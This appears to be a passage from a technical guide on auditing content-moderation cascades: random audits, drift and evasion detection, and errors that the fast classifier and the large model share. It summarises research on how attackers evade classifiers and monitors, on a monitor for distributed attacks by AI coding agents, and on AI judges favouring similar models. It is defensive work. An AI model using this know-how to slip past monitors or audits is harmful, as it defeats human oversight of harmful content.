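Any monitor can trigger an update, which retrains a small part of the classifier on 800 examples. About 60% are toxic comments that the classifier is likely to miss, including a group of identity attacks where the data identifies them. Another 25% are harmless comments with high scores, and 15% are uncertain cases. For comparison, Xin and colleagues retrained the classifier on 800 random examples, balanced between toxic and harmless.

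| Test and method | Toxic recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Later Civil Comments, no update | 0.8453 | 0.8151 |
| Later Civil Comments, random examples | 0.8501 | 0.8238 |
| Later Civil Comments, DriftGuard | 0.8777 | 0.8334 |
| DynaHate, no update | 0.7107 | 0.5568 |
| DynaHate, random examples | 0.8171 | 0.5864 |
| DynaHate, DriftGuard | 0.8523 | 0.6010 |

DynaHate consists of hate speech examples that people wrote to be difficult for classifiers, so it differs sharply from the ordinary comments in the original training data. Random examples alone produced about three quarters of the gain in toxic recall (the share of toxic comments that the classifier catches) on DynaHate.

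Part of the gain may come from the new threshold, which Xin and colleagues chose after retraining to target a recall of 0.85. They obtained 0.8523. They did not test the original classifier with a new threshold, so the contribution of retraining is unclear. Their published figures also imply that the false positive rate on DynaHate rose from about 63% to 71%. Macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for toxic and harmless comments, barely changed, from 0.5328 to 0.5343.

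The monitor for missed toxic comments used true labels, which a live service would not have immediately. This mattered most on Civil Comments, where only that monitor and the one for identity attacks detected a change. The identity attack monitor also relied on human annotations, and the three monitors that needed no labels stayed below their thresholds. The experiment also used true labels to select training examples. For live use, Xin and colleagues suggest replacing true labels with delayed reviews or disagreement between models. The messaging platform could use adjudicated audit results for both monitoring and selecting training examples, but it would have far fewer examples than the experiment had.

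### Keeping audited items out of training

A classifier that has trained on a message may recognise that message without having learned to recognise others like it. The operator therefore has to reserve some audited items for testing and never train on them. The safest method is to assign each item to training or testing at random as soon as it enters the audit, before anyone knows its audit result. Copies and near-copies should go in the same set. If one version of a scam is used for training and another for testing, the test will overstate the classifier's performance.

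Thresholds should also be chosen on separate data, because a threshold tuned on the test items will usually work better on them than on new ones. Kramár and colleagues used separate prompts for training, choosing thresholds and final testing. DriftGuard reserved half of its recent examples for setting thresholds and measured its results on another set.

On the platform, holding out half of the confirmed misses would leave about 25 for testing after four weeks. If the retrained classifier escalated 20 of them, its true catch rate on such misses could be from about 59% to 93%. Testing on 25 misses is enough to recognise a repair that has clearly failed, but not to choose between two similar classifiers.

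The operator should also run the retrained classifier on the reference set, which must stay out of training for the same reason. *TRACE* (2026) warns that after training on new data, a model's performance on its old data can change unpredictably, even when the correct answers have stayed the same. A classifier that now catches boosting offers might have started to miss an older kind of scam. Before release, the operator should review any violation that the old version escalated and the new one clears.

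After release, the daily audit supplies messages that neither version of the classifier has seen. If the repair in the worked example succeeds, weekly confirmed misses should fall from 30 to about 13. The operator should keep the temporary rule that escalates messages mentioning boosting until the new classifier is in place, then withdraw it for a random part of the traffic first. If audited misses in that part stay near their normal rate, the large model no longer needs to read every message on the topic.

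## Detecting inputs crafted to fool the fast classifier

When the gaming forum's cheat seller rewrites an offer until the fast classifier passes it, the large model would probably still flag it. Successful evasion adds only disagreements of this kind. The number of disagreements in the opposite direction should stay level, because few people have a reason to craft harmless posts that the fast classifier will escalate.

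### A trace on one side only

*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) lists three ways in which attacks differ from ordinary drift. Only the malicious items change, the changes depend on which classifier is in use, and they matter only if they make that classifier fail. Ordinary drift, such as that caused by a new game, changes both harmless and violating posts, so the fast classifier is likely to flag more harmless posts and miss more violating ones.

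The audit sample contains only cleared messages, so the operator has to compare it with the escalated messages to see this difference.

| Change | Confirmed misses in the audit | Escalations the large model upholds | Escalations it approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| New topic or slang | Rise | Often rise | Rise |
| New rule in the policy | Rise | Rise slightly | Little change |
| Evasion by senders the system used to catch | Rise | Fall | Little change |
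| Evasion by new senders | Rise | Little change | Little change |

Suppose a group of sellers on the messaging platform sends 300 violating messages a day, and the large model has been catching all of them. The sellers then learn to avoid escalation. Upheld escalations fall from 5,000 a day to 4,700, a drop of more than four standard deviations if messages are independent. Confirmed misses rise only from 1.8 a day to about 2.4, too little to build up in the CUSUM described earlier. The drop in upheld escalations is the earlier sign, but it would look the same if the sellers had left the platform, and only cleared messages can show which happened.

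Like evasion, a new policy rule produces disagreements in one direction. Replaying the reference set can show whether a new rule is the cause. Misses that come from the same accounts or use the same disguise suggest evasion, because a sender who finds wording that works has reason to reuse it.

### Predict-Detect

Sethi and Kantardzic built a detector called Predict-Detect for this kind of trace. It trains two models on the same examples but gives each a different half of the input features. The exposed model makes the decisions that users see. The hidden model judges the same items, but its answers never leave the system.

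A simple case shows why this might work. Suppose every legitimate item has two properties and every malicious item lacks both. If the exposed model requires both, an attacker who learns to satisfy it will produce items that look exactly like legitimate ones. If it requires only the first, the attacker has no way to find out that the second matters, so many of the attacker's items will lack it, and a hidden model that checks for it will disagree with the exposed model.

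The drawback is that the exposed model uses less information and may be easier to evade. Sethi and Kantardzic accept this because they consider detecting an attack and recovering from it more important than delaying it. On the five security datasets whose features they split, the model trained on the weaker half was only 0.1 to 4.2 percentage points less accurate than one trained on all the features. To keep the halves comparable, they rank the features by how informative they are and assign them alternately to each half.

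#### The alarm

For each item *t*, let *D*ₜ be 1 if the two models disagree and 0 if they agree. The system keeps a moving average:

*A*ₜ = *λ* × *A*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − *λ*) × *D*ₜ, where *λ* = (*N* − 1)/*N*

With *N* at 500, each new item has a weight of 1/500 in the moving average, and the weight of older items gradually shrinks. To estimate the normal level of disagreement, the system splits its training data into ten parts, trains both models on nine, measures their disagreement on the tenth, and repeats this for each part. It flags a possible attack when the moving average is more than three standard deviations from the normal level.

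People then label the next 500 items. If the exposed model's accuracy on them has fallen by more than three of its own standard deviations, the system confirms the attack and retrains both models on the new labels. Otherwise it discards the alarm.

#### Results

The experiments used one artificial dataset and three real ones: mouse movements by people and bots, phishing and ordinary web pages, and handwritten digits. Each stream had 20,000 items, half of them malicious. From item 10,000 onward, the malicious items came from a simulated attacker who had studied the exposed model's answers.

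The main comparison was with MD3, an earlier detector by the same researchers. MD3 tracks how many items the classifier is uncertain about and raises an alarm when that number changes. The table gives accuracy over the whole stream and uses the version of Predict-Detect that divides the features again each time it retrains.

| Data | Never updated | MD3 | Predict-Detect | Alarm with every true label |
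|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 74.2% | 74.2% | 93.7% | 95.7% |
| Mouse movements | 74.3% | 73.9% | 96.5% | 97.7% |
| Web pages | 68.9% | 68.5% | 91.3% | 93.8% |
| Digits | 71.9% | 71.7% | 92.9% | 95.6% |

MD3 missed all four attacks and did no better than a model that nobody updated. Predict-Detect detected all four and needed labels for only 2.5% of the items. In longer streams with five attacks each, MD3 raised four alarms for 20 attacks and Predict-Detect raised 20. A version that kept the same features hidden throughout raised 24, so some were false. It was also about two percentage points less accurate, but it never revealed the hidden features to an attacker who came back.

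MD3 failed because the simulated attacker discarded any item likely to land in the uncertain region. An operator who watches only messages near the escalation threshold has the same weakness, since the classifier passes a successful evader's messages with high confidence. But the comparison was also unfair to MD3, because the attacker took precautions against the kind of signal MD3 uses and none against a hidden model.

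Disagreement was also useful for choosing which items to label. In one test, 5% of the items were malicious, and people could label only 25 of the 500 collected after an alarm. Random selection gave a batch with about one malicious item (4%). Taking up to half of the batch from the disagreements raised this to about 12 (48%), and the F1 score over the stream rose from 0.66 to 0.84.

#### What carries over to a cascade

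Even the rarest attacks in these tests made up 5% of the stream, 500 times the platform's miss rate. If the platform used the same moving average for its audit, with *N* set to a day's 20,000 messages, three standard deviations would be about ten additional disagreements a day. Producing that many would take about 5,200 additional misses. The same principle of comparing two models applies, but the platform still needs the adjudicated counts and the CUSUM.

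The large model in a cascade is also less well hidden, because whenever it upholds an escalation, the sender sees the message disappear and learns something about what the model detects. An operator could come closer to Predict-Detect by auditing with a second large model, or a second prompt, that is never used to decide escalations.

### Two image classifiers with different mistakes

Monteiro, Albuquerque and colleagues (2018) tested a related idea on images in *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch*. An image altered slightly to fool one neural network may affect another network differently. The researchers separately trained two classifiers of different designs on the same task, then trained a third to tell altered images from clean ones using only the first two classifiers' outputs.

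About half the test images were altered, each just enough to fool one of the two classifiers. The detector was right 91% to 93% of the time on crafted alterations and 93% to 98% on images with added blur or noise. Its accuracy stayed above 90% on kinds of alteration it had not been trained on. It caught 91% to 97% of crafted images in a set of small colour photographs, compared with 21% to 89% for another method, which compares one model's answers before and after simplifying the image. The other method did better than the detector on handwritten digits.

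If the detector wrongly flagged 7% of clean items, it would raise about 1,400 false alarms in the platform's daily audit, compared with 20 from the large model. The attacks also targeted only one classifier at a time, so the results don't cover an attacker who tries to fool both.

### Is a distilled classifier different enough from its teacher?

Monteiro and colleagues require two models that perform about equally well and have "significant structural differences", and they trained theirs independently. A cascade usually meets the structural condition, because a probe or a set of decision trees works very differently from a language model that reads a policy. But a distilled classifier can't be independent of the model that labelled its training data. In the film-review experiment described earlier, for example, the teacher shared about two thirds of the student's errors. Those errors were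 on ordinary inputs, and the proportion may be different for crafted ones.

In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2025) trained the same small image classifier under different teacher models, altered images to fool each student, and checked whether the alterations also affected its teacher. They counted an alteration as transferring if it moved the teacher's output closer to its output under an attack aimed at the teacher than to its output for the original image.

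| Teacher | Alterations that transferred | Student's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 41% |
| B | 20% | 44% |
| C | 68% | 51% |
| D | 98% | 52% |

A transferred alteration did not always make the teacher wrong, so these percentages overstate how often both models failed. They also vary too widely to support any general assumption about distilled pairs. The table suggests a trade-off, because the students that were hardest to fool had the teachers that reacted most to the same attacks. Lee and Chung then developed a training method that made students more robust under the less helpful teachers, but with teacher B it also raised the transfer rate from 20% to 33%. Hardening a fast classifier this way may therefore reduce the number of evasions while making the large model worse at detecting those that remain.

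In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found that attacks on language models transfer more easily between models with similar internal representations, and that distillation increases both the similarity and the transfer.

The operator can measure how often its large model catches violating messages that fool its fast classifier. Suppose internal testers write 200 violating messages that the fast classifier clears, and the large model flags 120 of them. The large model's sensitivity to these evasions is 60%, well below the 90% assumed for the fast classifier's misses in general. Testers may be more or less skilled than real attackers, so this figure is an estimate that the operator needs to update as real evasions turn up.

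### The chance of catching one attacker

If the operator audits each cleared message with probability *r*, the chance of auditing at least one of an attacker's *k* cleared messages is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*k*

Only messages that the fast classifier clears count towards *k*, because the large model already reads the others. The platform audits 20,000 of 9.5 million cleared messages, so *r* is about 0.21%. The operator multiplies *r* by the large model's sensitivity to account for the evasions that model misses.

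| Attacker's cleared messages | At least one audited | At least one flagged, 90% sensitivity | At least one flagged, 60% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| 100 | 19% | 17% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 85% | 72% |

Doubling the audit to 40,000 messages a day would raise the chance of auditing at least one of 100 messages from 19% to 34%.

The last two columns assume that the large model recognises each message independently of the others. If all the messages use the same disguise, it may recognise all of them or none. If it has a 60% chance of recognising the disguise, the chance of a flag after 1,000 messages is 0.60 × 88%, or 53%, and more messages cannot raise it above 60%.

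The same arithmetic applies to other random checks. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies it to customers checking whether a provider ran an AI model honestly. If the provider has tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks of computation, checking 1% of the blocks finds the tampering about 65% of the time. The customer checks one bad block on average. A sender on the platform reaches the same point after about 475 cleared messages.

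### Auditing accounts as well as messages

Auditing messages drawn at random is less likely to catch attackers who send few messages. The operator can instead draw accounts at random and audit one message from each. Suppose the platform has a million active accounts. Then 20,000 audits a day give each account a 2% chance of being audited that day. The table compares three attackers whose messages all violate policy but pass the fast classifier. It gives each attacker's chance of having at least one message audited.

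| Attacker | Draw by message | Draw by account | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account, 1,000 messages in a day | 88% | 2% | 65% |
| 1,000 accounts, one message each in a day | 88% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| One account, one message a day for 30 days | 6% | 45% | 28% |

Drawing by account works best against attackers who spread their messages across many accounts, and works badly against a single busy account. Dividing the audits equally protects reasonably well against all three. The operator can still estimate the miss rate by recording each message's overall probability of selection, which now depends on how many messages its sender sent that day.

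*Magnet* (2026) points out that a detector judging each chatbot session separately can't recognise misuse spread over several sessions that each look harmless. Its alternative accumulates evidence about each user. On the platform, the large model could read a selected account's last 20 messages together rather than a single message. This costs more per account, so the operator might reserve it for a small part of the audit.

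Reading a whole account is most productive after a confirmed miss. If the audit finds one message from the seller who sends 1,000 a day, a follow-up can find the rest. These extra messages must stay out of the miss-rate estimate because the operator didn't select them at random.

### Auditing groups of similar items

Grouping near-copies lets one verdict cover many items. Qiao, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*, describe a system that Google used to detect sexual content in image advertisements. It first collected images that resembled known violations, came from accounts with past violations or received high scores from smaller models. It then removed duplicates and chose a varied selection. Fewer than 0.1% of 400 million images, or about 400,000, reached the large model.

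Google then applied each verdict to near-duplicate images, which doubled the number of advertisements labelled as violations. The system labelled roughly twice as many images as an earlier model, with higher precision, and helped cut views of image advertisements that violated this policy by more than 15%. Because the candidates came from known violations, known offenders and existing scores, the system could still miss a new kind of violation from a new account.

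The platform could have the large model audit one message from every large group of near-identical cleared messages. If there were 5,000 groups with at least 100 messages each, this would use a quarter of the daily audits. If the 720 scams that the fast classifier confidently passed in the earlier example formed one such group, the large model would be certain to read one on the first day, compared with a 78% chance under uniform sampling. Many groups would be greetings or newsletters that return daily, and the platform could skip those it had already checked.

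Giving every group the same small chance of selection would be a mistake, because a group of 720 copies would be no more likely to be audited than a single unusual message. The operator also needs to check that a flag is correct before applying it to a whole group, since one false alarm could otherwise remove hundreds of harmless messages.

#### Groups that span accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tested a monitor that groups similar conversations from different accounts as they arrive. The conversations were with AI coding agents, and the attacks were cybersecurity tasks divided among accounts. A small model gives every conversation a suspicion score. When the sum of the highest scores in a group passes a threshold, a language model reads the most suspicious conversations together.

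The monitor caught the divided attacks about 30% earlier than a monitor that evaluated each conversation separately. It added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. In two months of adversarial testing, it also caught ordinary attacks, because the testers reused variants of the same attack across accounts.

The advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. The experiments had 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, while the platform has about 10,000 cleared messages for each miss. The monitor also depends on individual scores being noticeable, even if weak. In a group of confident passes, scores around 0.001 might never add up to enough to flag the group, so the operator would still need to audit some groups regardless of score.

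### Attackers below the alarm

An attacker who adds fewer than about 475 misses a day can stay active for years without triggering a platform-wide alarm, because the added misses stay within the CUSUM's allowance and its score keeps drifting back to zero.

Someone who sends ten violating messages a day adds about 0.13 confirmed misses a week to the usual 12.6, or one about every 53 days. Reviewers therefore see the evidence, but they will overlook it if they only count confirmed misses.

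Comparing confirmed misses with one another can reveal an attacker who reuses an account. The platform confirms about 50 misses every four weeks. If they came from unrelated senders spread evenly over a million accounts, the chance that any two shared an account would be about 0.12%. Real senders are less evenly spread, but two misses from the same account would still justify an investigation. An attacker who sends 50 messages a day from one account, far too few to trigger the CUSUM, would have a 74% chance of producing such a repeat within four weeks. At ten messages a day, the chance would be 10%.

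An attacker who uses each account once would never produce a repeat. Reviewers would then have to link the cases by shared wording, contact details or payment instructions. These links are easier to find if each confirmed miss has a free-text note describing how it differs from what the fast classifier normally catches.

### What attackers learn from enforcement

When the operator removes an audited message, the sender learns that this version failed. At the platform's audit rate, a sender would see one such removal for about every 530 cleared violations, so random audits leak information slowly. Escalation reveals far more because the sender can see its effects every time. Immediately removing every similar message is a greater risk, because the attacker learns that the disguise no longer works and can start on another before the operator has identified the other accounts involved.

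Predict-Detect avoids the problem by never showing the hidden model's answers, but a moderation service can't always leave a known violation in place. One compromise is to act immediately on messages that could cause serious harm, and otherwise to wait briefly, find the related accounts and act on all of them together. Recipients remain exposed to the messages during the delay.

Whether audits deter anyone depends on the penalty as well as the chance of detection. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) connects audits of classifiers to older research on how best to combine the two in tax inspection and law enforcement. On the platform, each cleared violation has about a 0.19% chance of leading to a confirmed miss. Losing an account would therefore deter a seller only if the account were worth more than about 530 times the profit from one message, and few disposable accounts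 are worth that much. Blocking the seller's payment details or linked accounts would raise the penalty without more audits.

### Unpredictable selection

The formula for catching an attacker assumes that the attacker can't influence which messages the operator selects. Auditing every 475th message would take as much work as a random audit, but an attacker who worked out the pattern could avoid being audited. Auditing only at certain hours has the same flaw.

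*A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) simulated parties that try to cheat repeated audits. A randomised schedule caught a party that drifted steadily out of compliance after 1.3 rounds on average, compared with 5 rounds for a single audit. But it never caught a party that drifted only between audits, though that party did as much damage. A randomised schedule is therefore of little use if the audited party can tell when an audit is taking place.

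Moderation has an advantage here because the operator can decide whether to audit a message after it has been sent, when the sender can no longer change the saved copy. The decision should depend on a secret random number, not on anything the sender can see or calculate, such as the time or the message's ID. The audit rate doesn't need to be secret, because knowing that the operator reads one message in 475 doesn't help anyone predict which ones.

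Attackers can exploit selection based on the fast classifier's score more easily than uniform sampling. Under the score-weighted design described earlier, a message that the classifier confidently passes has a 1 in 2,950 chance of selection, so an attacker whose messages all score very low has only a 29% chance of being audited at least once in 1,000 messages. The half-uniform mixture raises this to 71%, and fully uniform sampling to 88%. The uniform part of the audit is therefore more useful against evasion than its effect on the precision of the miss-rate estimate suggests.

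### An attacker who controls the route

In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) describe cascades in which a safer language model answers requests that look risky and a cheaper one answers the rest. They calculate what would follow if an attacker could force requests to the cheaper model, but they did not carry out such an attack.

Bhatti and Vaddina examined 13 configurations that had looked safe and economical without an attacker. When the attacker forced every request onto the cheap route, 12 still had no recorded harm. In the other, the share of requests with a harmful outcome rose from 0.27% to 5.94%. The 12 offer limited reassurance because they all use the same underlying model, with different thresholds and two kinds of prompt, and that model happened to be safe without the cascade. Bhatti and Vaddina conclude that the harm from the attack depends on the model that requests are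 forced onto.

When the fast classifier in a moderation cascade passes a message without escalating it, the message reaches its recipient without going through another model that might refuse it. An operator can apply the same test by assuming that an attacker avoids every escalation and asking what protection remains. On the platform, that leaves user reports and the random audit, which would catch about 0.19% of the attacker's messages after delivery. An attacker who controls the fast classifier's score still can't control which messages are audited, because they are chosen uniformly at random.

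## When both models make the same mistake

A random audit can select any cleared message, but it reveals a miss only if the large model flags the violation. If both models pass a violating message, the audit records no disagreement.

How much the models' agreement proves depends on how often the large model catches that kind of violation. On the messaging platform, where the large model catches 90% of the violations that the fast classifier misses, its approval lowers the chance that a message is a violation from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100,000. Its approval doesn't lower the chance that a message is a kind of scam it can't recognise.

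### How disagreement can fall while misses rise

Suppose the operator retrains the fast classifier on confirmed misses, and the classifier now escalates 600 of the 855 daily misses that the large model can recognise. In the same week, sellers of stolen accounts start sending 1,000 offers a day in a code that neither model can recognise.

| Cleared messages per day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
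| Violations only the large model would flag | 855 | 255 |
| Violations both models pass | 95 | 1,095 |
| Total misses | 950 | 1,350 |
| Harmless messages the large model would flag | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Disagreements if the large model read everything | 10,355 | 9,755 |
| Confirmed misses in the audit sample | 1.8 | 0.5 |

Misses rise by 42%, while disagreements fall slightly and confirmed misses fall by 70%. An operator who still assumes 90% sensitivity would estimate 283 misses a day, about a fifth of the true number, and conclude that the repair had worked.

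Retraining the classifier weakens the audit even without the new code. It removes only misses that the large model can recognise, so the 95 shared misses rise from 10% to 27% of all misses, and the large model's sensitivity to the remaining misses falls from 90% to 73%. The operator therefore has to remeasure that sensitivity after every successful retraining.

### Where shared mistakes come from

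Distillation passes the large model's mistakes directly to the fast classifier. If the large model labelled coded offers as harmless in the training data, training rewards the fast classifier for allowing them too. In the film-review experiment described earlier, the teacher shared about two thirds of its student's errors. The overlap can be much smaller when one model doesn't learn from the other. For example, GuardChain's second model could share at most about 80 of the fast classifier's 2,307 misses on unfamiliar attacks, although it may have trained on some of those attacks.

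Two models can also overlook the same rules in a policy. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave several models Bluesky's moderation policy and asked them to cite the rules behind their decisions. Across 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled, Gemma 4 never cited 50.3% of the 177 rules, and Qwen3.5 never cited 47.5%. Both models left out the same 40.1% of the rules, compared with about 24% if their omissions had been independent. Many of these rules probably didn't apply to any of the posts, so the overlap doesn't prove that the models made mistakes. But if both overlook a rule that does apply, comparing their verdicts won't reveal the mistake.

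#### Similar mistakes in unrelated models

Using a large model from another company doesn't guarantee different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company matched more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

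The 60% figure can't be applied to a cascade, because two wrong yes-or-no verdicts always match. It also doesn't show how often two models are wrong on the same question. In a second, more relevant experiment, Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because the grading model marked a wrong answer correct whenever it had made the same mistake. A large model that audits a weaker fast classifier can overstate the classifier's accuracy in the same way.

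Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from a measure that does suit yes-or-no verdicts, called error consistency:

error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Here "observed" is the share of items on which the two models are both right or both wrong. "Expected" is what that share would be if their errors were independent, which is *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) for models with accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂. A result of 0 means the errors overlap only as much as expected by chance, and 1 means the models are always wrong on the same items. In the film-review experiment, the accuracies were 79.4% and 80.4%, so the expected share was 67.9%. The observed share was 86.5%, which gives an error consistency of 0.58.

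Goel and colleagues extended the measure to account for the probabilities models assign to answers and for whether their wrong answers match, then applied it to 130 language models. They compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that mistakes became more similar as accuracy rose. They also had nine models judge the written answers of others. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. All nine judges favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after adjustment for accuracy.

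These tests used knowledge and reasoning questions, not moderation tasks, and they don't establish that similarity caused the favourable scores. They suggest that replacing the large model with a more capable one may reduce errors without making the remaining ones more independent. A preliminary analysis by Goel and colleagues suggested that newer architectures such as Mamba, which GuardChain uses for its second stage, might not make mistakes more diverse either.

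#### Why a probe may fail differently

Choosing two models that work in different ways may reduce the number of mistakes they share. For example, a linear probe, like the one in Anthropic's cascade, uses a chatbot's activations, while an external classifier is a separate language model that reads the conversation.

Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe with two external classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teaming. The two external classifiers ranked the exchanges more similarly than the probe and the small external classifier did, although all three were trained on data from the same distribution. Combining the probe's score with the small classifier's also stopped more attacks than combining the two external classifiers' scores. The researchers chose the weights for each combination on the test data, which inflates the results, but equal weights worked nearly as well for the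 probe and small classifier.

The finding supports pairing a probe with a large model that reads text. It doesn't show how many misses the pair would share, because two classifiers can rank exchanges differently and still both pass the same dangerous one. Ordinary cleared messages also differ from red-team attacks.

### Why the large model is not a gold standard

The large model may make enough mistakes that shared ones are not rare. A well-trained classifier can sometimes outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which models had to apply several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if the verdict under every policy was right. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3%, and OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%. Accuracy on each policy could be much higher than these scores, since with ten policies and independent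 errors, for example, 46.3% would correspond to about 93% on each. Even then, an audit that covers ten policies could contain many wrong verdicts.

#### Seven systems and the same hate speech

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, tested how much the choice of system matters. Each hateful sentence in their test combined "all" or "some", one of 125 groups of people, a hateful phrase and, in most cases, a call for hostility or harm. There were 958,500 of these, and positive and neutral sentences brought the total to about 1.34 million. They used the same hateful phrases for every group, so differences in results between groups could not come from the rest of the wording.

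Seven systems scored the sentences from 0 to 1: the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, Google's Perspective API, and the language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. Average scores for hate speech ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. The standard deviation across the systems was above 0.2 for 98 of the 125 groups. Hateful sentences about "woke people", for example, averaged 0.943 on Mistral's service and 0.417 on OpenAI's.

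Mistral's service appeared to flag sentences that scored above 0.629 and OpenAI's above 0.40, so the two could score a sentence differently and still both flag it. Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave the language models no definition of hate speech, so their results include differences in what the systems count as hateful. A written policy might reduce those differences.

#### Newer comparisons with a written policy

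In the more recent Bluesky study, the models did read the full policy. People judged 27 of 1,000 randomly chosen posts to be violations. The table compares the systems' verdicts with those human labels.

| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's own moderation | 100% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Gemma 4 | 42% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% |

All four models found far more violations than Bluesky's existing system, but even the best missed a third of them. The sample contained so few violations that the true recall of the best models could be anywhere from just under 50% to just over 80%. If the platform's large model caught 67% of the violations the fast classifier missed, instead of the assumed 90%, about 310 violations a day would get past both models instead of 95.

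Recall was higher, at 84% to 88%, on posts that resembled known violations but that Bluesky had not labelled. An operator who tests the large model only on such posts could therefore overestimate its recall on ordinary traffic.

Models also differ in the kind of errors they make. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. The newer GPT-5.4-mini did better but still missed 19% of the harmful items. A model like OLMo would make an audit look reassuring, because it would often agree with a fast classifier that had let a violation through.

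Moderation systems differ partly because their policies differ. In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026), Llama Guard 3 flagged 28% of the material, while OpenAI's moderation model flagged 2% and ShieldGemma 1%. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags fell under a rule against specialised advice, which therapists often give.

Models that flag similar shares of content can also disagree about which items to flag. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), three safety models flagged 14%, 17% and 20% of answers on average, but each was more sensitive to different kinds of harm. Kappa between pairs of them ranged from 0.47 to 0.66. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a kappa below 0.20 for most pairs of toxicity classifiers. It attributes the higher values, up to 0.38, to shared training data or similar designs rather than real consensus about harm. Choosing the large model that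 agrees most with the fast classifier could therefore mean choosing the one that shares the most mistakes with it.

### Checks that can find shared mistakes

#### Human review of agreements

The most direct check is for people to read a random sample of the messages that both models passed. On the platform, shared misses normally occur once in about 100,000 agreements. At the reading speed assumed earlier, about 44 messages an hour, finding one would take about 2,300 hours.

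The 1,000 coded offers a day are easier to find, because they raise the rate of shared misses to one in about 8,700 agreements. If reviewers read 1,000 agreements a day, which takes about 23 hours of work, they would find a shared miss every nine days on average and have a 97% chance of finding at least one within 30 days. Reviewing agreements can therefore detect a large shared failure, but it can't measure the normal rate of shared misses in a reasonable amount of review time.

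Reviewers' errors matter more here than in adjudication because almost every message is harmless. If reviewers wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless messages, they would report 30 false misses in 30,000 agreements, alongside three or four real ones. In the Bluesky study, the two annotators initially disagreed on 31 of the 1,000 random posts, more than the 27 they finally counted as violations. Every suspected miss therefore needs a second reading.

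Reviewers also should not know which messages the models agreed on, since this could influence their verdicts. The operator can mix agreements and disagreements in one queue and hide the models' answers.

#### Planted items

Planted items are test messages whose correct verdicts the operator already knows. They greatly reduce the reading needed to measure how much the models' errors overlap. Suppose the operator runs 200 planted violations through both models. The fast classifier misses 40, and the large model misses 20. If their errors were independent, about four violations would get past both. If 14 get past both, the large model catches only 26 of the 40 that the fast classifier missed, or 65%, compared with 90% of all 200.

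The result depends on where the planted items come from. If the operator plants only past violations that the large model flagged, the model will appear to catch nearly everything. Better sources are fraud investigations, user complaints, and specialists in a particular language or kind of crime. Even these cover only violations that someone already knows about, so a model that catches every planted item may still miss violations written in a new code.

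The operator should run planted items through a copy of the system so that users never receive them, and keep them out of both training and the miss-rate estimate. It can also put some in the review queue to measure how often reviewers overlook violations.

#### User reports

Recipients know things that neither model can read in a message, such as whether the goods arrived, so they can report violations that look harmless as text. But many violations go unreported, and some people report messages just because they dislike the sender.

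The operator should send a sample of reports about cleared messages directly to human reviewers. Filtering the reports with the large model first would save work, but it would discard reports of violations that the model can't detect. Several reports about similar messages that the large model classifies as harmless would be a good reason to investigate.

#### A third model

A third model can direct reviewers to agreements that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose it reads the roughly 20,000 daily audit messages that both other models passed. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and catches half of the shared misses, reviewers would read about 200 messages a day and find one shared miss every ten days, or one per 2,000 messages read. Random review would find one per 100,000. This advantage depends on the third model recognising violations that the large model doesn't.

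One candidate is CoPE, a 9-billion-parameter model that reads a written policy and answers 0 or 1. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained it on the same content under contradictory policies, so that the correct answer depended on the policy's text and not on general ideas about harm. On their own hate-speech test, CoPE had an F1 of 91% and GPT-4o had 87%. On harassment, CoPE scored 73% and GPT-4o scored 30%, because GPT-4o missed 83% of the violations. Both scored 84% on an outside hate-speech benchmark.

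CoPE started from Google's Gemma 2, but it isn't fully independent of OpenAI's models. Most of its training labels came from a moderation tool powered by GPT-4. The researchers had the tool label each item under two wordings of the same policy, then mainly reviewed the items whose two labels differed. If GPT-4 made the same mistake under both wordings, the wrong label could enter the training data without anyone checking it. An audit that checks only disagreements can miss shared mistakes in the same way. The researchers labelled most of their test data in a similar way, so their tests may also overstate CoPE's accuracy.

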